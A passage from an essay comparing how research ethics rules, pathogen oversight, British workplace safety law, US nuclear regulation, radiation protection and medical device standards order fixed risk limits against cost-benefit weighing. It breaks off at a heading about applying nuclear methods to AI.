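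Fair selection also affects the weighing, because risks and benefits depend on who takes part. One case in the article is a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The vaccine left the American market after it appeared to cause about one extra case of a dangerous bowel obstruction per 10,000 children. Rotavirus killed fewer than 5 in a million American children, so the vaccine would cause at least 20 obstructions for each death it prevented. In some developing countries the virus killed nearly 1 child in 200. If the vaccine prevented all those deaths, it would prevent about 50 for each obstruction, and if it prevented 80% of them, about 40. Emanuel and colleagues conclude that a trial could be justified in those countries, provided that children there would get the vaccine if it worked. Reviewers would need to know which children the trial would enrol before they could do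 this calculation.

The seven requirements allow some flexibility. Emanuel and colleagues call five of them substantive and treat independent review and consent as procedures that other procedures could sometimes replace. They also write that the requirements "may have to be adjusted and balanced" for different types of research. Their examples suggest this means using a different protection in place of consent when nobody can give it. If it also meant that a very valuable study could proceed with weaker consent, consent would no longer be a gate.

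### American rules and the Declaration of Helsinki

In the United States, a research ethics committee, known as an institutional review board (IRB), may approve a study only if it meets every criterion in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020). The first is that researchers minimise risks by using procedures that fit a sound research design and do not expose participants to unnecessary risk. The second, also given in ECU's *Criteria for IRB Approval of Human Research* (2021), is that the risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and the importance of the expected knowledge. Later criteria cover fair selection of participants, consent, safety monitoring and privacy.

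The regulation does not require boards to apply the criteria in that order, but the first affects what the board weighs under the second. Suppose a trial plans two spinal taps for each participant when one would answer the question. The first criterion rules out the extra tap however valuable the knowledge is, whereas a board that started with the weighing might decide that the knowledge justifies both. The first criterion therefore acts as a gate for avoidable risk, and the board weighs only the risk that remains.

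These rules treat scientific validity only as part of minimising risk, not as a separate criterion, and a board may rely on other people to judge it. University of Nevada, Reno's manual *DHHS Regulations* (updated August 2026) still applies the federal criteria and adds that "responsible officials" confirm the design is sound. The university also lets its board adapt the criteria for minimal-risk studies that no federal agency funds or regulates.

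The *WMA Declaration of Helsinki*, the World Medical Association's international code for medical research, revised in 2024, calls for qualified researchers, a rigorous design, independent review and an objective important enough to outweigh the risks. Its passage on risks and benefits comes before its passage on scientific requirements, but it does not call for weighing a study's risks and benefits before checking its design.

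The Declaration is clearer about priority, stating that the purpose of gaining knowledge can never take precedence over participants' rights and interests. It plainly allows taking a blood sample purely for research, which a literal reading of this rule would forbid because the needle is slightly against the participant's interests. The rule therefore makes most sense as a protection for rights such as consent, with smaller interests weighed against the study's benefits.

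### Two procedures for the weighing

Neither text explains how to compare risks with benefits when a trial mixes treatment with procedures that serve only the research. If a committee adds up all the risks and benefits together, the benefits of a promising drug can offset the risks of a dangerous procedure that does nothing for the patient. Ethicists call this a package deal, and there are two rival methods for preventing it.

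*The ethical analysis of risk in intensive care unit research* (Weijer, 2004) explains component analysis, which Charles Weijer and Paul Miller developed. A committee first divides a trial's procedures into therapeutic ones, which evidence suggests may benefit the participant, and nontherapeutic ones, which only help to answer the research question. Therapeutic procedures must meet the standard of clinical equipoise, which means that expert practitioners honestly disagree about which treatment is better. Nontherapeutic procedures must carry as little risk as sound design allows, and the knowledge gained must justify that risk. If participants cannot consent, the risk of the nontherapeutic procedures may exceed the risks of daily life only slightly.

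David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the net risks test in response to the other procedure. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) describes the steps. The committee minimises the risks of every procedure, then asks whether each procedure's potential benefit to the participant makes up for its risks. Any risk left over is a net risk, which must be low enough and justified by the value of the research. Finally, the committee checks that the net risks of all the procedures together are not excessive. A later version by Annette Rid and Wendler has seven steps and begins by checking that the study has sound methods and at least minimal social value.

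A trial might compare a new drug for liver disease with the standard drug, then take a liver biopsy from every patient to study how the drugs work. The biopsy results do not affect anyone's care. Under component analysis, the drug passes if experts disagree about which treatment is better. The biopsy passes if the researchers need it, cannot use tissue that doctors would take anyway, and will learn enough to justify the risk. Under the net risks test, the drug poses no net risk if it looks at least as good for the patients as the alternatives, but all of the biopsy's risk counts as net risk.

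So far the two procedures lead to the same decision. Suppose experts already know the new drug works as well as the standard one but causes more nausea, and the researchers want to use it because doing so would teach them something about the disease.

| Part of the trial | Component analysis | Net risks test |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, experts disagree about which is better | Passes | Passes if it looks at least as good as the alternatives |
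| New drug, known to cause more nausea for the same benefit | Fails, however valuable the knowledge | Can pass if the extra nausea is minor and the knowledge justifies it |
| Biopsy for research only | Can pass if necessary and justified by the knowledge | Can pass on similar grounds |
| Drug and biopsy together | Passes if each part passes | Also needs a check on the combined net risk |

Under component analysis, equipoise is a gate, because no amount of knowledge gained can justify giving patients a treatment that experts consider inferior. Under the net risks test, reviewers may weigh that disadvantage against the knowledge the study would produce, as long as the risk isn't excessive.

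Wendler and Franklin Miller argue that the gate gives arbitrary results. A study might keep people with depression off medication for a time so that researchers can scan their brains. Because the scans are nontherapeutic, component analysis can allow the study if the risk is reasonable. A treatment trial that left one group without medication for the same length of time, at the same risk and for equally valuable knowledge, would fail because the untreated group does not meet equipoise. They also find the line between the two kinds of procedure unclear, since even a scan done purely for science occasionally benefits a healthy volunteer by finding a treatable brain tumour. And component analysis requires committees to minimise only the nontherapeutic risks, although a treatment can carry avoidable risks too.

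Weijer and Paul Miller had challenged their critics to find an alternative that protects participants, lets research proceed, explains how doctors may offer a trial to their own patients, handles trials with a mixture of procedures and sets standards for consistent judgements. In their response, *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007), they argue that the net risks test does none of these. Their complaint about standards is partly fair, because a committee needs to know what counts as "excessive" before it can apply the final check. But component analysis has a similar weakness, because it also leaves the committee to decide when knowledge is worth the risk of a biopsy.

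Much of the dispute is about whether a doctor's duty to a patient stays the same inside a trial. In a later debate, Hey, London and colleagues defended equipoise as the best framework for justifying patients' participation in research, while Rid and Franklin Miller replied that research ethics need not follow the norms of clinical practice. If patients are entitled to competent care even in a trial, a treatment known to be worse should be ruled out before any weighing. But if they can knowingly accept a small loss for the sake of research, as healthy volunteers do, it is hard to see why that loss should not be weighed against the benefits.

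Committees can use both assessment procedures. Westra and de Beaufort (2011) argue in *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* that conventional assessment misses some net risks and that the two procedures are especially useful together. There are also signs of convergence on how strict to be about package deals. In Rid and Wendler's sixth step, committees consider whether the benefits of other procedures in the study justify a net risk, a kind of justification that both assessment procedures were meant to rule out.

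Bernabe and colleagues object to the order of steps in both procedures. Decision researchers first identify risks and benefits, then evaluate how much they matter, then look for ways to reduce the risks, and only then decide. Both procedures mix these tasks, and the net risks test minimises risks before anyone has fully identified them. Bernabe and colleagues argue that a committee member who immediately cuts an "unnecessary" risk has made an unstated judgement about what the study needs. They are probably right about that, but it does not undermine the rule in the American criteria, because the final comparison in their order also uses the risks that remain after reduction.

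Bernabe and colleagues illustrate the evaluation step with an example that uses only weighing. A committee scores two drugs on six items and multiplies each score by a weight, which is 1 for grave adverse effects and 0.4 for dosage. An advantage of 50 points on dosage therefore cancels a disadvantage of 20 points on grave adverse effects. Bernabe and colleagues want committees to use such scores to find disagreements among their members and focus the discussion. If a committee decided by the total alone, more convenient dosing could make up for worse grave adverse effects.

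### Consent, fair selection and emergencies

None of these rules would allow a trial that enrols people secretly, whether it could save one million lives or ten million. A risk-benefit comparison shows whether a study is worth its risks, but it does not give researchers permission to impose those risks on a particular person. Emanuel and colleagues argue that enrolling people without their authorisation uses them as a means to ends they may not share.

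Fair selection of participants works in a similar way. Researchers once recruited some groups for risky studies because those groups were easy to recruit, even though less vulnerable people could have met the scientific needs. This may make a study cheaper and quicker, but Emanuel and colleagues hold that efficiency cannot override fairness. The condition still allows scientific judgement. For example, researchers should exclude people who face a much higher risk than other participants.

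Researchers also cannot use unrelated benefits to justify a study's risks. Emanuel and colleagues exclude payment and extra medical services from the benefits, because otherwise a sponsor could make even the riskiest study look favourable by paying participants more.

Consent does not make up for failing another requirement. In the 1990s, researchers tested new drugs for chemotherapy nausea by giving some cancer patients a placebo, although effective drugs already existed. Emanuel and colleagues judge these trials unethical even if every patient signed a consent form. Doctors needed to know whether the new drugs were better than the old ones, which a comparison with a placebo could not show, and the patients given the placebo suffered avoidable vomiting.

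Consent affects how much risk a study may impose. American rules set no fixed upper limit on the risk to competent adults who agree to take part, so reviewers weigh unavoidable risks to them against the study's expected benefits. In *Should IRB role include risk benefit analysis*, Franklin Miller reports that he and his co-researchers oppose setting any such limit in advance. For people who cannot consent, guidelines commonly cap net or nontherapeutic risk, and this cap partly replaces consent as a safety gate.

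Emergency research can sometimes proceed without consent, because a patient whose heart has stopped cannot give it and there may be no time to find a relative. Emanuel and colleagues allow such studies under strict guidelines. They consider equipoise the most important because it leaves a patient no worse off for enrolling. American rules also require that the study offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit and that researchers consult the community beforehand. The exception therefore doesn't depend on the study being especially valuable to others. A study that merely observed dying patients would not qualify, even if future patients stood to gain a great deal.

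Weijer considers the American exception too restrictive because it applies to the study's total risk. Patients in intensive care face grave dangers with or without a trial. If a trial compares treatments in equipoise, he argues, the added risk comes only from research procedures, which are often just a few extra blood tests and the copying of data. He cites a trial of fluids and catheters that had to stop enrolling patients during a long federal investigation into whether it exposed them to undue risk. His argument depends on the committee judging equipoise correctly. If one treatment is known to be worse, patients assigned to it face a serious added risk that his method does not count.

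### How consistently review boards decide

Studies of review boards have found large differences in what they require. *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials* describes a survey of 104 American boards about research on adults with impaired decision-making. Only 56% said they would always or very frequently require researchers to determine whether intensive care patients were capable of consenting. Half said they would require the patient's assent, or respect for the patient's dissent, that often. Federal rules did not specify such safeguards for these adults, so boards had to devise their own.

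Even low-risk studies face different ethics reviews in different countries. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* cites a study that tested an information pamphlet and a questionnaire for elderly patients and their doctors in 11 European countries. The review requirements and the time to approval varied widely. National laws explain part of the difference, and the lack of a structured way to analyse risk may explain some of the rest.

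Supporters of component analysis have some evidence that people can apply it consistently. *Risk in emergency research using a Waiver of/ exception from consent* (McRae, Ackroyd-Stolarz and Weijer, 2017) examined 70 emergency studies, published between 1996 and 2000, that had enrolled patients without consent. Physicians and bioethicists independently rated the risk of the nontherapeutic procedures. Most reviewers rated 62 of the studies as minimal risk, and only two studies were rated as probably above it. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.89.

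That is much better agreement than the animal committees showed on whole applications, but the reviewers had an easier task because they rated only one part of each study. They did not have to decide whether equipoise existed or whether the knowledge justified the risk. One of the researchers had also invented the method, and the study had no comparison group of reviewers working without it. The study shows that reviewers can agree about the size of a small added risk, but not that component analysis would make real boards more consistent in their final decisions.

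### Research on dangerous pathogens

An experiment that makes a flu virus more contagious may have no human participants, so an IRB might never see it. The main danger is to the public, who cannot consent. In December 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for such work called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). It covered research that the department was considering funding and that would probably create, transfer or use a pathogen enhanced to spread or cause disease more readily.

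The framework had eight criteria. Independent experts had to find the research scientifically sound. The pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. The potential benefits to society had to justify the risks. There could be no equally effective but less risky way to answer the question. The investigator and the institution had to have shown that they could work safely and respond to accidents. The remaining criteria required responsible communication of the results, funding that allowed continuing oversight, and ethical justification.

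The weighing is third on this list, before the search for safer alternatives and the check on competence. A proposal had to meet all the criteria, but reviewers did not have to apply them in the listed order. Doing so would make little sense, because reviewers cannot estimate the expected harm from accidents until they know how well run the laboratory is. The funding process did impose one sequence, in which the special review came after an agency had judged a proposal's scientific merit and was considering paying for it.

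In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy to replace the framework. It combined oversight of enhanced pathogens with oversight of other research open to misuse, and was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that paused funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens dangerous new properties. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than a year.

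The new policy came out in July 2026, and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) called it "an explicit prohibition" (Salgado, 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*). According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, the government will no longer fund seven kinds of experiment. They include work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus, and research on "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Under the 2017 framework, a large enough benefit could justify making a virus more transmissible, but for federally funded research a gate has now replaced that weighing.

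Outside the seven banned categories, researchers and universities must still identify work with any pathogen that could cause serious harm and weigh its risks and benefits before they apply for funding. They therefore make this first assessment before the funding agency's reviewers have examined the design, and they have an interest in the result. An independent board will replace the funding agencies in reviewing projects that may fall under the ban. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years.

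Scientists disagree about which experiments the gate should cover. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. According to Huxiu, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Forty projects that officials paused in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and critics say that some of the paused antibody research has no direct connection to a dangerous pathogen. With a gate, reviewers don't have to weigh each banned experiment, but someone still has to decide which experiments it covers, and a vague boundary can stop work that poses little danger.

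The policy gave agencies 120 days, until late November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. It covers only federally funded research, and Congress would have to pass a new law to extend control to privately funded work. The NIH is also revising its laboratory safety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), open until 19 October, proposed extending the rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards, strengthening the local committees that check how laboratories contain these hazards, and removing unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research.

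## Risk limits and cost tests in engineering safety

Engineering regulators often set their safety gates as numerical limits, which avoids some of the vagueness of the ban on risky pathogen research. They still have to decide whether to apply the limit before or after weighing costs and benefits, and the rules for workplaces, nuclear reactors, radiation and medical devices differ on this.

The rules also differ in what regulators must compare. Under some, they compare the benefits of an activity with its risks, as an ethics committee does. Under others, they accept the activity and compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. For example, a regulator can require a chemical plant to fit a better valve without deciding whether society needs the chemical.

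### Three bands of risk in Britain

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in eastern England. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. In the document that followed, HSE described the use of "tolerable" for industrial risk as new. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the idea of tolerable risk to hazards in general and sorts them into three bands, with guideline figures for a person's annual risk of death.

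| Band | Workers | Public | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

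The top band is a gate, because no benefit from the activity makes a risk there acceptable. The "exceptional reasons" amount to a waiver.

HSE built the bands from three simpler rules that regulators have used. A fixed limit gives each person the basic protection they are entitled to, but it can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits avoids waste, but it sets no ceiling on anyone's risk. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories. In the combined scheme, the limit governs the top band, cost comparison is the main test below it, and good industrial practice applies throughout.

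Inspectors usually begin by checking that a company follows recognised good practice, which they expect whatever the estimated risk. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, for example, the guard must be there even when someone uses the machine for only a few minutes. The risk limit still has priority, although inspectors usually consider it later.

Outright bans are rare. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, which makes exposure very hard to control. Officials considered cost even here. They have kept the ban because alternatives exist and controlling the risk would take disproportionate effort.

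### Reasonable practicability and gross disproportion

The phrase "reasonably practicable" gets its legal meaning mainly from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. The owner could omit the measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows. In guidance for its inspectors, HSE interprets the case as supporting a bias towards safety that should grow with the risk.

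A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the money value of the harm it prevents. The disproportion factor, D, is the highest ratio of cost to benefit that does not count as gross. If a sprinkler system costs £3m and prevents harm valued at £1m, the ratio is 3. Plain cost-benefit analysis, in which D is 1, rejects the system because it costs more than the harm it prevents. The company must install the system if D is 10, but need not if D is 2.

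No formula sets D, so the company and the inspector have to argue about it case by case. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example in which an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, including £1,336,800 for each death, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. HSE thinks D is unlikely to be above 10 here, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend about £93,000. The sum is small for an accident that could kill 20 people because the plant has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding during its lifetime.

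These calculations depend on estimates that may be badly wrong. HSE warns that some inputs can vary by a factor of three or more. It says a measure has not clearly failed if its ratio exceeds D by less than that factor, unless the analysis already uses the extreme value. The sprinkler system fails when D is 2, but its ratio of 3 is only 1.5 times D. If the harm it prevents could be worth £3m instead of £1m, the ratio falls to 1 and the company has to install it.

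Even at a factor of 10, the company may refuse to install an £11m system that prevents £1m of harm. It cannot refuse on grounds of cost when the risk is above the limit, because HSE does not accept cost-benefit analysis as a justification for intolerable risk. If the £3m system is the only way to reduce a worker's yearly risk of death from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000, the company must install it or stop the work.

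The test is also tougher than it looks in two other ways. HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford a measure, and if several options pass, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and only a little less safe. But the test seldom forces a business to close. If a company could not carry on its essential business without a dangerous design, HSE may have to accept the design and ask only how to make it safer. An old plant can also lawfully be riskier than a new one, because adding a safeguard later usually costs more than designing it in.

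### Adequate protection in American nuclear law

Congress also combined a gate with a cost test, but it defined the gate in words rather than numbers. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Another section lets the NRC order further measures to protect health or minimise danger.

The difference between the two matters most for backfits, which are changes that the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed. By the end of the 1970s, its backfit rule had critics on both sides. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident said the rule had not made the agency examine older plants systematically, while others said that needless backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule, which required that a backfit substantially increase protection and that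 the increase justify its costs. The rule exempted backfits needed to ensure that a plant posed "no undue risk", the agency's other name for adequate protection.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued the NRC, arguing that the law never allowed the agency to consider cost when ordering backfits. The NRC told the court that the exemption covered existing standards of adequate protection, which plants had to meet whatever the cost, but that the agency would consider cost before adopting a stricter standard.

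In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the commission must ignore cost both when it defines adequate protection and when it applies that standard to a plant. Once a plant meets the standard, the commission may order further improvements and may use strict cost-benefit analysis to choose them. The court struck down the commission's 1985 rule because it let the agency consider cost in the standard itself.

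The court relied partly on the Act's wording, which mentions safety but not cost, and partly on its history. It also quoted the Commission's reasoning in a 1973 case about the Maine Yankee plant that "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed". A plant's benefit does not change how dangerous it is, and the law requires the NRC to assess the danger. This is a good reason not to let the need for electricity influence an estimate of risk. It does not show that a needed plant should meet the same standard as an unneeded one, because someone who favours a single weighing can estimate the danger honestly and still accept more of it in return for more electricity. On the court's reading, Congress chose not to allow that trade-off.

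Unlike many regulators, the NRC may not weigh costs even when it sets the level of its gate. But the court also accepted that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, so the NRC must decide how much risk to allow, and the ruling gives no method for doing so. An official who cannot cite cost may still consider it when judging what level of risk is "adequate". Judge Williams agreed with the result but did not join the long discussion of the standard because he saw no dispute between the parties about its scope.

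The NRC issued a revised rule in 1988. According to the NRC's guidelines, the rule keeps cost out of "ensuring, defining, or redefining adequate protection" and out of enforcing existing requirements. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

British and American law treat safeguards beyond the required minimum differently. In Britain, a sprinkler system that costs three times what it saves can be compulsory even when the risk is already below the limit, because the cost test is weighted towards safety. An American regulator who required a backfit's benefits to match its costs would reject the same system, unless the plant needed it for adequate protection, in which case cost would not matter.

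### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order to overhaul the NRC. It criticizes the agency for guarding against remote risks without properly considering the cost. The order requires the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power, as well as safety, when it licenses reactors. The agency must decide on a new reactor within 18 months, and it can require design changes after construction begins only under stringent conditions.

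An executive order cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act, and this one requires officials to follow applicable law. The 1987 decision therefore still prevents the NRC from offsetting inadequate protection with a reactor's benefits. The order does have support from a 2024 statute it quotes, which bars nuclear licensing from "unnecessarily" limiting the benefits of nuclear energy. Requirements for adequate protection are presumably necessary, so the statute and the older standard can coexist. They will be harder to reconcile if the NRC ever cites the demand for power as a reason to redefine "adequate."

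So far the reforms have mostly changed how applicants may show that they meet the standard. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026 that would:

- let applicants propose alternatives to fixed limits on such things as temperature, pressure or dose without seeking an exemption;
- stop the NRC from ordering changes to certified designs merely to make reactors more standardised;
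- let operators use estimates of accident probability to show that a change needs no prior approval.

The proposal keeps the requirement of "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection. The NRC was aiming to finish it around the end of the year or early in 2027. In October the agency completed a narrower rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls that rule the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the order. The rule lets applicants use test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has demonstrated, but the NRC still judges the safety of the commercial plant.

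### Radiation protection

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice underlies most countries' radiation rules, begins with the benefits. Its 2007 recommendations set out three principles:

1. Justification: any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm.
2. Optimisation: doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account.
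3. Dose limits: in planned activities, no individual's total dose from regulated sources should exceed a set limit, which is 20 millisieverts a year for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 for the public.

The ICRP begins with justification because it assumes that no dose is completely safe. Under its linear no-threshold model, the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, even at very low doses. A regulator who checked only the dose limit would allow toys containing a little radioactive material if they exposed each child to far less than the limit. The ICRP considers such toys unjustified, however small the dose, because the exposure serves no worthwhile purpose.

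Governments usually decide once whether a whole practice, such as nuclear power, is justified, not plant by plant. That justification can lapse, as when a power station closes and no longer produces electricity. Focus Fusion, a website about fusion energy, gives this lack of production as the reason decommissioning policy aims to reduce the remaining hazard step by step.

The weighing is done first, but the dose limits take priority over its result. Even a practice with large benefits must keep every worker within the limit, because the people who receive the dose are often not the people who benefit. The limits do not apply to patients, whose doctors expose them for their own good, so a patient may receive a radiotherapy dose that would be unlawful for the attending nurse.

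The ICRP's radiation limit for workers is close to Britain's general upper limit on risk to workers. Under the linear model, 1 sievert adds very roughly 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, so the worker limit of 20 millisieverts adds about 0.1 points, or 1 in 1,000. The ICRP's limit for the public adds about 1 in 20,000, half of Britain's limit for the public.

ALARA then works much like the British cost test. Suppose a shield would spare each of 100 workers 1 millisievert a year for 20 years, a total of 2 sieverts. Under the linear model, it would prevent about 0.1 deaths. HSE's 2003 figures double the value of preventing a death to about £2.67m if the cause is cancer, so the shield is worth about £267,000 before any disproportion factor. But if such small doses do no harm, the shield is worth nothing. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules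 affect public health?*, explains that at low doses scientists find it far harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. They therefore cannot easily settle which value for the shield is right.

This uncertainty underlies the most disputed of the American reforms. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA from its rules while keeping the dose limits, as McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. Facilities would instead take specified precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the agency objects that ALARA is subjective and that continually reducing very low doses, "with no stopping point", can undervalue an activity's benefits. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA in January. In August the NRC's chairman, Nieh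 (2026), refused to extend the proposal's public comment period.

The word "reasonably" was supposed to set the stopping point, but inspectors and operators had to decide what was reasonable each time. Fixed precautions would be more predictable, but they would remove the general duty to look for cheap ways to lower doses that are already within the limits. McDermott reports the agency's answer that the limits are well below levels associated with health effects. However, Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) notes that the limits are based on the linear model. If that model is right, a worker who receives the American annual limit of 50 millisieverts takes on roughly a 1 in 400 chance of fatal cancer from each year's dose.

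Nieh's statement that the exposure standard is not changing is true of the ordinary annual limits, but Pillsbury describes a new process that would let a worker receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if a previous year's dose was low enough to cover the excess. The gate would then limit the dose over several years more than the dose in any single year. Under the linear model, this makes little difference to a worker's total risk, although it lets the total dose come closer to the sum of the annual limits.

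### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, leaves most discussion of benefit until the manufacturer has dealt with the risks. Under the 2019 edition, the manufacturer first sets criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies what could go wrong, estimates each risk and compares it with the criteria.

If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must consider controls in a fixed order. An insulin pump, for example, could kill a patient who types 50 units instead of 5. The first choice is a safer design, such as a pump that cannot deliver a dose that large. The second is a protective measure, such as an alarm that makes the patient confirm an unusual dose. Warnings and training come last, since a tired patient may forget them.

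The standard lets the manufacturer argue that a device's medical benefits outweigh a particular risk only if that risk remains too high and no further control is practicable. For example, surgery to implant a defibrillator can cause a serious infection, and sterile technique reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. If the remaining risk exceeds the manufacturer's criteria, the manufacturer may still show that the device saves many more patients than infection harms. If the evidence does not support this, the risk stays unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or its intended use. Finally, the manufacturer weighs all the remaining risks together against the device's benefits.

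A large enough benefit can excuse a failure to meet the criteria for acceptable risk, so those criteria are not gates. The duty to try practicable controls is much closer to a gate. For example, a pump still needs its dose limit even if it saves lives, just as a clinical trial must leave out an unnecessary spinal tap even if the trial is valuable.

The patients who bear a medical device's risks usually also receive its benefits, so trading one against the other is easier to justify for them than for people living near a reactor. The European Union's device regulation requires manufacturers to minimise all known risks and to weigh any remaining risk against the benefits, even if that risk meets the manufacturer's own criteria for acceptable risk.

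### The four orders compared

| Field | Order of checks | What a benefit cannot excuse | Main reason for the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace safety | Risk limit, then a cost test for each further safeguard | Risk above the limit, barring exceptional reasons | Everyone has a claim to basic protection, and beyond that safety should not cost grossly more than it is worth |
| American nuclear law | Adequate protection, then a cost test for further safeguards | Inadequate protection | The statute makes safety a duty, and the need for a plant does not make it safer |
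| Radiation protection (ICRP) | Net benefit of the practice, then optimisation within dose limits | A dose above the limit, except for patients | Any dose may do harm, so exposure needs a reason |
| Medical devices (ISO 14971) | Risk controls, then benefit against residual risk that is still unacceptable | Leaving out a practicable control | Benefits should not excuse avoidable risk |

The British and American cost tests cover only safeguards. Parliament, Congress, planners and customers decide separately whether the chemical plant or reactor is worth having. Radiation rules, by contrast, include that kind of decision at the start, and the device standard includes it near the end. The timing differs partly because of whose benefit is at stake. A government can judge in advance whether society should use nuclear power at all, but a manufacturer cannot say whether a defibrillator is worth its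 risk of infection until it knows how far that risk can be reduced.

### Arbitrary limits and weak estimates

Critics of numerical limits can fairly ask why the boundary is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000. British officials relied partly on precedent. For accidents that could kill 50 people or more, HSE proposes treating a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year as intolerable. This figure comes from a single case, the industrial sites on Canvey Island, near London, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE itself doubts that the figure suits very different dangers, such as dam failures or crushes in sports stadiums.

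Cost affects the limits too. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the residents' yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, although its general limit for the public is ten times higher. It explains that refusing permission for a new development is cheap compared with making an existing one safer. That is sensible, but it means the stricter figure partly reflects cost as well as what every person is entitled to.

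Another objection is that nobody can measure some of these risks. An engineer who estimates a 1 in 15,000 yearly chance of disaster cannot confirm it by watching one plant for a few decades. If the true chance is three times that, the plant is exactly at the limit for an accident that kills 50. In the 1987 case, the Union of Concerned Scientists also complained that the NRC relied too heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the chances of many smaller failures. The court struck down the rule for other reasons without ruling on this complaint. The NRC now proposes to give such estimates a larger role.

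HSE replies that its figures are guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, not "rigid benchmarks", and that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, 1 in 21,438 construction workers died at work, about a twenty-first of the rate at the limit. In agriculture, forestry and related work, the figure was 1 in 12,984. Public concern about an activity often matters more than the numbers in deciding whether its risk is acceptable. For most everyday hazards, good practice determines what a company should do, without any need to estimate the risk.

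This reply answers the charge of arbitrariness better than it defends the limits. If almost every workplace is far below 1 in 1,000, moving the boundary to 1 in 2,000 would change few decisions, but then most of the protection comes from good practice and the duty to keep reducing risk, and little comes from the gate. An industry's average can also hide a small group of workers in much greater danger, for whom the limit may matter a great deal. Companies also don't always treat the figures as loosely as HSE intended. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise the targets and report that industry widely uses the 2001 document.

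Weak estimates are also a problem for cost-benefit weighing. The £93,000 in the chemical plant example depends on a 1 in 100,000 chance of explosion, so a tenfold error in that chance would change the sum tenfold. The same error changes a gate's decision only if the true risk and the estimate lie on opposite sides of the limit. A gate is therefore less sensitive to errors about very safe or very dangerous plants, but a small error near the limit can reverse the decision.

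### Whether nuclear methods suit AI

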